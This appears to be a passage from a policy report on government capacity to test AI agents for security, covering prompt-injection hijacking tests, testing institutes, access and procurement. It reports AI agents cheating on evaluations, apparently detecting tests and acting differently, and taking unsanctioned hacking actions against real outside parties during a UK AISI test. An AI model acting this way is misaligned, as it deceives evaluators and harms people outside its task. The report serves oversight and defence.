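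The institute also repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% on one attempt to 80%. As in Gray Swan's benchmark, the rise was smaller than independent attempts would have produced, because some tasks were much harder than others. One task was to send a harmless email, while another was to steal and delete the user's five largest files and then demand a ransom. The ransom attack rarely succeeded, but it would do so much damage that the institute advised evaluators to look at each task's success rate as well as the average.

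The GLM-5.2 assessment used fixed and adaptive attacks. For the fixed attacks, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and scenario, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. The adaptive test covered only one malicious task, so it supports a rough ranking of the models but not a reliable estimate of how often attacks would succeed on other tasks.

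The result of an assessment also depends on which models the attacks were developed against. After the public competition in which contestants hijacked all 13 models, researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A strong model can therefore seem more secure than it is when tested only with attacks written to beat weaker models.

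### What can spoil a result

Government testers from eight countries and the European Commission ran into many practical problems when they tested AI agents together (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Their main aim was to improve testing methods, so they kept the models anonymous.

In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some exposed the agent to a planted instruction, and others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. The average pass rate was about 46% for a large closed-weight model and 23% for a smaller open-weight one.

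An agent also failed a task if it refused a harmless request or could not work its tools, so a failure does not always mean that the agent did harm. The agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and one run of each, chance alone could move a pass rate of 46% by about 8 percentage points in either direction.

The testers also tried using two other models as judges. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were too lenient in most languages. In one case they classified a request to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. Red teams need automated judges to score tens of thousands of attempts, but a lenient judge undercounts successful attacks. If a judge misses half of them, 300 attempts with no recorded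 success are compatible with a true success rate as high as 2%, rather than 1%.

**Too little effort or computing.** The other part of the joint exercise measured hacking ability. Two open-weight models made ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the harder benchmark, one model had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failures, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. More capable models might make better use of a higher limit, so UK AISI recommends checking in advance where extra tokens stop helping. On the easier benchmark, about half of the tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a single attempt at each would have been a poor measure.

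A model's settings can also affect its test results. One of the two models did markedly worse when testers raised its temperature, which controls how random its output is. The full report and UK AISI's summary differ on which model it was.

**Models that detect tests.** Some agents in the joint exercise appeared to detect that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. In one, an agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". This can distort results in either direction, since a model that detects a simulation may do things it would refuse to do in reality, or may behave better than usual.

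Models can also cheat on evaluations, which makes them look more skilled than they are. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's records for cases where a model had solved a task in a way that defeated the task's purpose. One benchmark asks agents to exploit a specific flaw in a server. In at least 4.8% of the records, the agent had succeeded by other means, such as overwhelming the server until it stopped responding. On another benchmark, CAISI found that two OpenAI models had looked up published solutions online.

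Developers can also make their models look better by choosing which tests to report. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as US models released about two months earlier. CAISI used benchmarks it had fixed in advance, including some that were not public, and found V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models.

Test results can be misleading when the test differs from the real deployment. The joint exercise used simulated tools, and one simulated code-search service rejected a common search format that the real service accepts. Agents that used this format failed for a reason that would not arise in practice. Some agents ignored planted instructions only because they had copied them as ordinary text, so an agent can pass such a scenario without recognising an attack. The benefits office has the same problem if a supplier tests the agent on short typed letters,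 because real applicants upload scans, photographs and long medical files.

More realistic tests can create risks of their own. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a hacking test. The test took place in controlled networks built to resemble real ones. Testers who give a model realistic tools must therefore make sure it cannot use them on other people's computers.

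An AI system may change after its security is assessed. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is dated 8 July. According to NIST, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 14 August. The benefits office's provider could likewise replace the agent's model at any time, and the office could itself change the risk by giving the agent a new tool. MITRE is a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, and its *AI Red Teaming* argues for repeated red teaming during development, deployment and use. The office could upload its 300 test letters again after every change, but it would also need new ones because the provider may have trained the latest model to resist the old ones.

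### What the office can conclude

A sound finding about the agent would be narrow. It might be that testers wrote 300 different attacks on a named version of the model in the first two weeks of March, and that none of their letters made the agent open another claimant's file. The report would specify that the testers could upload letters but could not see the agent's reasoning, and that the agent had its filters on and its usual tools. It would also give an upper limit of about 1% on the success rate of attacks of that kind and list the kinds the testers had not tried.

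The office could use this finding to compare two suppliers that had faced equally determined testers, or to decide which of the agent's actions a clerk must approve. The finding does not prove that the agent is secure, because the next fraudster may write a letter unlike any of the 300. A single successful letter, however, would be enough to show that the agent is vulnerable.

Testers can be more certain about permissions than about a model's behaviour. If the office says its agent can open only the file of the claimant who sent the letter, testers can read the access rules and try to open another file with the agent's account. They would still have to look for bugs in the software that enforces the rules, but not estimate how often the model obeys a hidden instruction.

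## Government testing institutes: staff, money and access

The benefits office would struggle to produce such a finding about its agent on its own. It would need people who can write 300 different attacks, a provider willing to let them attack its model, and money to repeat the work after every update. Several governments have set up central institutes for this kind of testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from 2023. Its US counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department.

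These institutes concentrate on the most advanced models. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it chose systems likely to match or surpass the most capable ones available. Its staff might therefore test the language model inside the office's agent, but they would be very unlikely to test a fraud model with 100 features.

### The parts of assessment capacity

To assess AI systems well, a public body needs specialist staff, access to models, computing power, secure facilities, steady funding and independence. An institute that lacks any of these can still publish results, but those results may mislead the people who rely on them.

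An institute without specialist staff can run public test sets but cannot attack a model in ways its developer has not prepared for. In hijacking tests by the US and British institutes, new attacks worked far better than existing ones, and an institute without such staff would have missed them.

If developers refuse early access, testers get a model on the same day as attackers. If developers allow only ordinary customer access, testers may miss a weakness that a filter happened to hide.

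The amount of computing available limits what testers can find. In 2026 AISI reported that standard evaluations cap how much computing an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes both the agent's measured ability and the apparent speed of AI progress. Large samples are also expensive. If each attempt cost $2, a test with the 30,000 attempts needed to confirm a very low success rate would cost $60,000, and 40 such tests would cost $2.4 million.

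Secure facilities protect unreleased models and reports of unfixed flaws from theft. They also keep AI agents under test from reaching computers outside the facility. A developer that doubts an institute's security has good reason to withhold its model's weights. Some tests need classified premises, for example when testers check a model's answers against secret information about weapons.

Testing institutes need steady funding because developers keep replacing their models. If an institute loses a third of its staff when a grant runs out, it must recruit and train new people before it can repeat last year's tests. Meanwhile, developers release new versions that it has not examined.

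Outsiders cannot know whether an institute that lacks independence has left out an unwelcome finding, even if its tests are excellent. Pressure to do so can come from ministers or from developers, who can end voluntary access in response to a critical report.

More money would help with most of these problems, but it cannot buy access to a closed model whose developer refuses.

### Budgets, staff and workload

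The best recent figures on the two institutes come from the annual report of UK AISI's parent department (DSIT, 2026), *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) story.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | "Tiny", according to the AP |
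| Work completed | More than 30 models tested by March 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Developers that cooperate | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | The same four and xAI |

The $80 million (roughly £60 million) is an inference from the AP's statement that CAISSI receives about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The AP cites no budget document for that ratio or for the $10 million, so both are better evidence of scale than of exact spending. CAISSI can also draw on evaluators from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. If those agencies pay the evaluators' salaries, $10 million understates what the US government spends on this work, but the uncounted spending would have to reach about $70 million to close the gap.

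The gap is also about to grow. In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million ($161 million) for UK AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even if spread over four years, that would add about $40 million a year, four times CAISSI's entire allocation.

When the British institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher, he recalled in a post for the AI Security Institute in May 2024. By then the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and it has since more than tripled that number. CAISSI could not afford a team of that size. If a specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

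The institutes' figures for completed work count different things, so they don't show that the smaller institute gets more done. One model can go through separate evaluations of its hacking skill, knowledge of biology and resistance to hijacking, and an evaluation can be anything from a rerun of a public benchmark to a long search for new attacks. A better measure would be how many serious weaknesses each institute found that the developer had missed. Both have found some, and CAISI's discovery of the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent shows that a small team can find important ones.

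### Access that others can withdraw

UK AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of the leading AI companies, and that changing this would take legislation.

That goodwill was not enough in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official reason was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos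 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. The reversal allowed developers to share their models again but did not require them to.

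A developer that gives testers two weeks before a launch could release the model before they started, if the delay is seventeen days. A British law could require companies that sell their models in Britain to give early access, but the US government could still forbid them to comply. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had earlier in the year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

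CAISI's access is also voluntary, but CAISI has the advantage of being in the developers' own country. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's policies. Edwards reports that the agreements cover testing before and after release and allow tests in classified environments. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI also began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could eventually make developers more willing to grant deep access, because testers might not need a copy of the weights.

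The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, request access to a model to evaluate it. This legal power protects testers if a developer decides to withdraw access, but it does not supply specialists who know what to ask for. A tester who gets only query access also has the same blind spots whether that access comes from the law or from an agreement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not spell out what that means in practice.

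### Directors and independence

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, had started by early May and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Frequent changes of director make it harder to plan tests that take a year to develop. An AI developer may also hesitate to share sensitive information under an agreement signed by someone who has already left.

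According to ABC News, officials at the centre were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP attributes this to two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but extra money would not reassure a foreign buyer who suspected that the White House had edited a finding about an American model. The centre's decision to stop publishing its research makes such suspicions harder to dispel.

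The British institute has also changed leaders. Its director in December 2025 was Beaumont, who mentioned in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) having joined only a few months before. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). There is no sign of a vacancy like the one at CAISSI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is not independent of the government. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also has the job of attracting AI investment. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents support for British AI firms and protection from threats as parts of one package. In September the government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according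 to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gives the government expert advice, but a senior figure at the institute now helps to shape policies that the institute's findings might later call into question.

So far the institute has been willing to publish unwelcome news. In late November it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. That warning was fairly easy to publish because it criticised no particular company or minister. AISI showed its willingness more clearly on 28 September, during the dispute over access, when it published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in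 simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute was then hoping to regain early access to OpenAI's models.

### When the tester's own security fails

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), some AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against people and organisations outside the test. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused harm, and none of the agents tried to break into its other systems.

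Only two of the seven models tested misbehaved: Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The overall rate of 8% therefore describes neither model well. Some agents also found and used material that earlier ones had left online, so the nine runs are not independent evidence about Mythos 5.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the limit of what the models could do. It used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations but not in this one, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not flag unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

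UK AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and had not reconsidered quickly enough. It had some warning from its own tests. In April it described an experiment in which an agent confined to a test environment worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite measures to prevent this. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, it reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

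Mistakes in the test's design may have contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to the agent within the intended limits. These instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. The institute had not told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models trained to behave well would not need such instructions.

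After the incident, the institute set out to add network controls to its hacking tests and to introduce real-time monitoring that could block actions outside a test's scope. Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default, and would check that every task could be solved in the intended way. On 1 October, two months after the incident, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

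The institute deserves credit for its rapid containment and detailed public report. But it left out a control that it was using elsewhere, even though it had more than 100 technical staff and, according to Bloomberg, the best funding of any government-backed AI body. Staff and money to build secure facilities evidently do not guarantee that somebody will check them each time the models improve. An institute with a tenth of the staff would find such checks harder still. The institute also investigated itself at first, although it said it intended to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, carry out an independent review.

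### Institutes with fewer resources

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations similar to UK AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If Bloomberg is right about UK AISI's funding, it has more money than any of them. They can save money by sharing tools. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. A new institute that uses Inspect can spend its first year writing attacks rather than building software to run and score them.

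Governments can also divide up the work. Japan and Singapore took part in the joint exercise that tested agents in nine languages, which few institutes could have done well alone. In May 2026 UK AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, and in July UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Institutes that use the same software also share its faults. If a scoring program counted some successful attacks as failures, five institutes using it might all report that a system is more secure than it is, and their agreement would look like confirmation. At least one of them should rerun a sample of the tests with different tools.

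### Should governments compete on pay?

AI companies pay more than governments do, so a sceptic might argue that a government should buy tests when it wants them rather than run an institute. A company can always outbid a ministry for a particular specialist, and a specialist who leaves the ministry after a year takes the training with them. The sceptic could add that developers' own staff know their models best, and that private firms sell testing to anyone who needs it.

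The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff even though, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, it offers lower salaries than the private sector. Pay is evidently not the only thing that attracts specialists. Government testers can do work that few other employers offer, such as examining unreleased models from several rival companies. The institute also argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. However, the headcount does not show how long people stay or whether the best staff leave first.

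CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, gives the centre access to people it would have struggled to hire because of the pay gap. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a research agreement under which the government chose the subject, chemistry, and the company developed 600 questions and ran them on roughly 30 models. Government staff also contributed their knowledge of the risks. The questions are not public, so developers cannot train their models on them.

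The partners announced the arrangement in February 2025 and published their first benchmark in October 2026, 20 months later, so it cannot quickly replace a testing team. Scale also works for private customers, and a government that relied entirely on such firms would need to know whether a supplier was also earning money from the developers it tested. Governments still need someone who can recognise a weak test, which takes much the same skills as writing a test.

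Governments can afford to compete for the staff of one central institute, but not for a team in every agency. Raising the cost of 40 specialists from $250,000 to $400,000 each would add $6 million a year, which is more than half of CAISSI's present allocation but a small sum for a national government. If 400 agencies each hired five specialists at the higher price, the total would be $800 million a year, and there might not be 2,000 suitable people to hire.

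## Cybersecurity agencies, regulators and departments that use AI

Most public bodies that have to judge the security of an AI system also have other work to do. A tax authority collects taxes and a data protection regulator handles complaints, and neither can recruit specialists the way a central testing institute does. These bodies first have to find out which AI systems they are using, and some have not done so.

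### Counting the systems

US law requires federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the inventories. The 2025 total was 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, including 1,818 that had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That article reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. The two articles probably used different versions of the 2024 inventory.

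Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA's count went from 18 to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed mainly to listing research projects that the agency had previously left out. Even without NASA, the government would have added about 1,000 uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that reported uses had already nearly doubled at 11 agencies, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

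The public inventory deliberately excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also lets agencies certify that they use AI in off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each use, unless it is "high-impact". The Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses in June 2025, 65 of which were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such exemptions can be reasonable, since a public description of a tax fraud model might help people evade it, but the agency's own security staff still need the complete list.

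Other gaps are failures, such as the incomplete entries GAO found in the inventories for fiscal year 2022. The Small Business Administration published no inventories from 2021 to 2024, and its officials told GAO that poor documentation and staff turnover kept them from working out why. The agency's first inventory, in March 2026, listed only seven uses, all at an early stage, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The missing inventories may therefore have done little harm, but an agency without a list of its AI uses cannot tell whether a newly announced flaw affects it.

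Agencies also have to decide which uses need a risk assessment. They had until April 2026 to apply minimum risk management practices to certain high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory. Agencies had presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but then decided they weren't, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

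A benefits office could make the same argument about its fraud score. An investigator reviews claims with high scores and makes the final decision, so the score is arguably not the principal basis for refusing anyone. But claims with low scores are paid without review solely because of the score, and a fraudster who has fooled the model will have a low score. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The fraud score clearly meets that test.

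### Who can read a test report

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing body. According to GAO's summary, some officials had trouble getting access to technical experts, such as data scientists, who could evaluate contractors' proposals, and officials also found the costs of AI hard to understand. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, but GAO chose the Defense and Homeland Security departments partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so smaller agencies may well have more trouble.

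Britain has similar shortages. When the National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2023, 37% of the 87 that replied were using AI, and 70% described skills as a barrier. The office later found that one in three government cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. These figures are old for a fast-moving subject, and the vacancy figure covers all cybersecurity work, not only AI security.

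Hiring another security specialist may not solve the problem. Attendees at events for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) reported that cybersecurity and AI training overlap very little, and that the two professions use different terms. A network specialist might accept a supplier's claim that an agent "blocked 99% of attacks" without asking how many different attacks the supplier tried. A data scientist might ask that question but overlook that the agent's account can open every file in the office.

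Protecting privacy requires another kind of knowledge. According to *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, a separate GAO report found that agencies do not adequately address the privacy problems AI creates.

### What a buyer can demand

The office's contract with a supplier determines much of what its staff can find out about a system. The contract should require test reports that state the version of the model, the safeguards in place, the testers' access and the number of distinct attacks they tried. Without those details, the office cannot compare one supplier's results with another's.

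The office also needs the provider's written permission to run its own tests. Otherwise, a red team that uploads hundreds of letters with hidden instructions looks like an attacker to the provider, which might suspend the account before the tests are finished. The contract should specify whether the office may share its results with other agencies.

A list of components lets the office check whether a newly discovered software flaw affects its systems. Logs matter most after an attack, because without reliable logs the office may know that someone stole medical letters but not whose letters they were. The logs should record each action the agent took, the documents it had read beforehand and the version of the model that was running. The office should store them where the agent cannot alter them.

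Notice of model changes is particularly valuable when the office rents a model. GAO found that some agencies buy AI as a service. The vendor supplies outputs on an ongoing basis, so the agency never holds a fixed product to test once and keep. The office could ask for 30 days' notice and continued use of the old version during that time. The notice should also cover any fallback model the provider redirects some requests to.

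The contractor that built the fraud model might agree to all of this to keep a customer, but a large language model provider has less reason to change its standard terms for one benefits office. Executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever possible, which is quicker but tends to mean accepting the seller's usual terms. But the orders also directed agencies to consolidate purchasing in GSA, which can bargain on behalf of many buyers. GSA's testing agreement with CAISI could help it decide which terms to bargain for.

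Agencies could also learn from each other's contracts, but none of the four that GAO examined in depth was systematically recording what it had learned, such as which terms on testing or data rights had worked. OMB wants agencies to share this knowledge through an online repository run by GSA. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

Agencies sometimes get AI without asking for it. GAO found that some companies had introduced AI to agencies that had not specified a need for it, and people who worked with NIST on its profile found it hard to tell when a product contained AI. If a routine update added an AI summary to the office's document viewer, clerks might start relying on summaries that a planted instruction could distort. The contract for the viewer should require the supplier to ask before switching on such a feature.

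### Control frameworks

Government security staff mostly work from catalogues of controls, meaning safeguards such as restricting who may open a file. US federal agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework. They categorise a system by risk, select controls from a NIST catalogue, put them in place and have an assessor check them. An official then authorises the system, and staff monitor it in use.

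Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn in *SAFE-AI* that assessors used to ordinary software may miss AI threats because AI systems behave less predictably. Their framework, from MITRE, adds AI threats to the familiar assessment process. Assessors divide a system into environment, platform, model and data, then identify which controls address each threat in each part. To assess access control at the benefits office, for example, they would check who can log in to the server where the contractor trains the fraud model (environment), which tools the agent's account can use (platform), who can replace the model's weights (model), and who can change the labels on past claims (data).

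*SAFE-AI* requires organisations to assume that a model changed by exposure to sensitive data now contains that data, and to protect the model accordingly. A language model fine-tuned on claimants' case files would therefore need the same protection as the files.

The framework includes more than 30 pages of questions and answers for interviewing the people who run a system. These interviews can reveal that nobody knows who labelled the training data, but the office would still need red teaming to test the model itself.

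MITRE wrote *SAFE-AI* because NIST had not yet adapted its catalogue to AI. NIST has since begun drafting overlays, which are selections of catalogue controls tailored to a type of system. The planned overlays cover prediction, classification, language models and agents, so the office could use one for its fraud model and another for its agent. NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile to help organisations set priorities for securing their AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. In January 2026 the profile was still a preliminary draft, with a full public draft and a final version to follow.

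People who discussed the profile with NIST said that it was often unclear who in an organisation was responsible for AI risk, and that security chiefs were already fully occupied with daily operations. A longer checklist could make this worse unless it helps security chiefs decide what to do first. MeriTalk reports that Jennifer Franks, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity, advises treating an agent as a user with its own identity and narrow access that expires, which is a sensible early step. The office's agent, for example, could have access to one claimant's file only while it processes a letter.

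### CISA's losses

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the obvious place for a US civilian agency to ask for help. It was created in 2018 to protect federal systems and critical infrastructure such as power grids, and it can issue binding directives to other agencies.

CISA lost about a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than a thousand departures, including experts in AI security. CISA also missed the first round of government access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. It got full access to a preview version in June but received no clear guidance from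 the White House (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026).

CISA is hiring again. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, Sabin (2026) reports that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance in November, and that the agency planned to hire at least 600 more. Together, these recruits would roughly equal the number of staff who left, but replacing the lost experience will take longer. CISA also has no permanent director, and senators from both parties oppose the president's nominee.

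President Trump's executive order on AI security gave CISA several duties, such as guiding other agencies on using AI to defend their networks and helping rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools. In June, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, cited the order as proof that the agency would play a leading part. But in October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI's security risks. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The task force has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, which are CISA's field.

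*As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA may still be contributing out of public view. In November a White House spokeswoman told Sabin that the administration was taking a "whole-of-government approach" to cybersecurity, which does not explain the omission. An anonymous source familiar with Trump's thinking came closest to giving a reason earlier, in May, saying that Trump associates CISA with Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. That may explain why CISA lost influence in general, but the account is second-hand and predates the task force.

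Some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts, so restoring its old size might not be enough. CISA still publishes useful guidance, including the joint advisory on distillation and advice on handling reports of software flaws. A small group can write guidance for every agency at once, but testing an AI agent inside one benefits office takes several people weeks, and a smaller CISA is least able to give that kind of help.

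### The British and European agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It can draw on secret information about attackers, but it is not a regulator and cannot order a department to switch off a vulnerable AI system. It has worked with the UK AI Security Institute on how developers should handle reports of bypassed safeguards, combining its knowledge of attackers with the institute's knowledge of AI models. The US has the same two kinds of body in separate departments, but one has lost staff and the other is small.

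The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports member states and drafts certification schemes. It does not run the defences of national departments, so a benefits office in Portugal or Poland would turn first to its own country's cybersecurity agency. ENISA can save those agencies from each writing the same guidance, but it cannot make up for a national agency's lack of staff to send to departments that need help.

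None of these arrangements guarantees that a department will get its AI system tested. CISA can issue directives requiring an agency to fix a known flaw, which neither the NCSC nor ENISA can do. But for a weakness that a model learned in training, CISA would have to order something other than a patch, such as removing an AI agent's access to email.

### Regulators under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to name at least one authority that checks whether AI systems comply with the law and at least one that oversees the bodies that certify such systems. Under Article 70, these authorities must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. These staff must also know the relevant standards and laws.

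This mix of expertise makes sense for a case like the benefits office. A security specialist might show that an employer can use the fraud model to find out whether a job candidate once applied for an allowance. A data protection lawyer would have to decide whether that breaks the law, and a fundamental rights specialist might notice that the proposed fix would delay payments to disabled applicants. Few people could do all three jobs. A small country would struggle to keep one specialist in each field busy, and would find it even harder to replace one who resigned.

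The Act requires "sufficient" staff but doesn't give a number, so it is hard to say how many states comply. States had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. Even a state that has named an authority may not have staffed it properly. Every two years, each state must report to the European Commission on its authorities' money and staff, and the state itself assesses whether they are adequate.

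Understaffed authorities would also be unable to make full use of their legal powers. They can demand the training data for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but finding 50 mislabelled claims among 20,000 takes expertise. The Act partly addresses this by having the Commission designate testing facilities that can give national authorities technical advice. A small state could then employ staff who know which questions to ask and rely on these facilities to answer them.

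### Dividing the work for the benefits office

The benefits office could divide its work in the same way. Its own staff have to answer questions that depend on its records and its duties to claimants. A shared service, which might sit in a cybersecurity agency or a central purchasing body, could do work that many departments need. A specialist institute would examine the language models the departments have in common.

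| Question | Who should answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI systems does the office use, and who can change them? | Office staff | They know what the office has bought and which features clerks use |
| Which actions need a clerk's approval? | Office staff | The answer depends on what a mistake would do to a claimant |
| Are the labels on past claims correct? | Office staff | Investigators have to recheck the facts |
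| Can the office pay people with its AI systems switched off? | Office staff | They would have to do the work by hand |
| Does a supplier's test report support its claims? | Shared service | Every department needs the same skill |
| Can applicants fool the fraud model? | Shared service | Testers need practice and access to the model, but not to unreleased products |
| Does the agent obey instructions hidden in letters? | Shared service, with office staff | Testers need the office's real permissions and realistic documents |
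| How well does the underlying language model resist new attacks? | Specialist institute | Good tests need deep access, and one result serves every department |
| Does the language model contain a backdoor? | Specialist institute | Testers need the weights, and may still miss it |

Even if a shared service does the testing, the office needs at least one person who keeps the list of systems, knows the contracts and can explain to the testers what would hurt claimants most. Without that person, the testers might spend three weeks trying to make the agent produce offensive text and never check whether it can change a bank account number.

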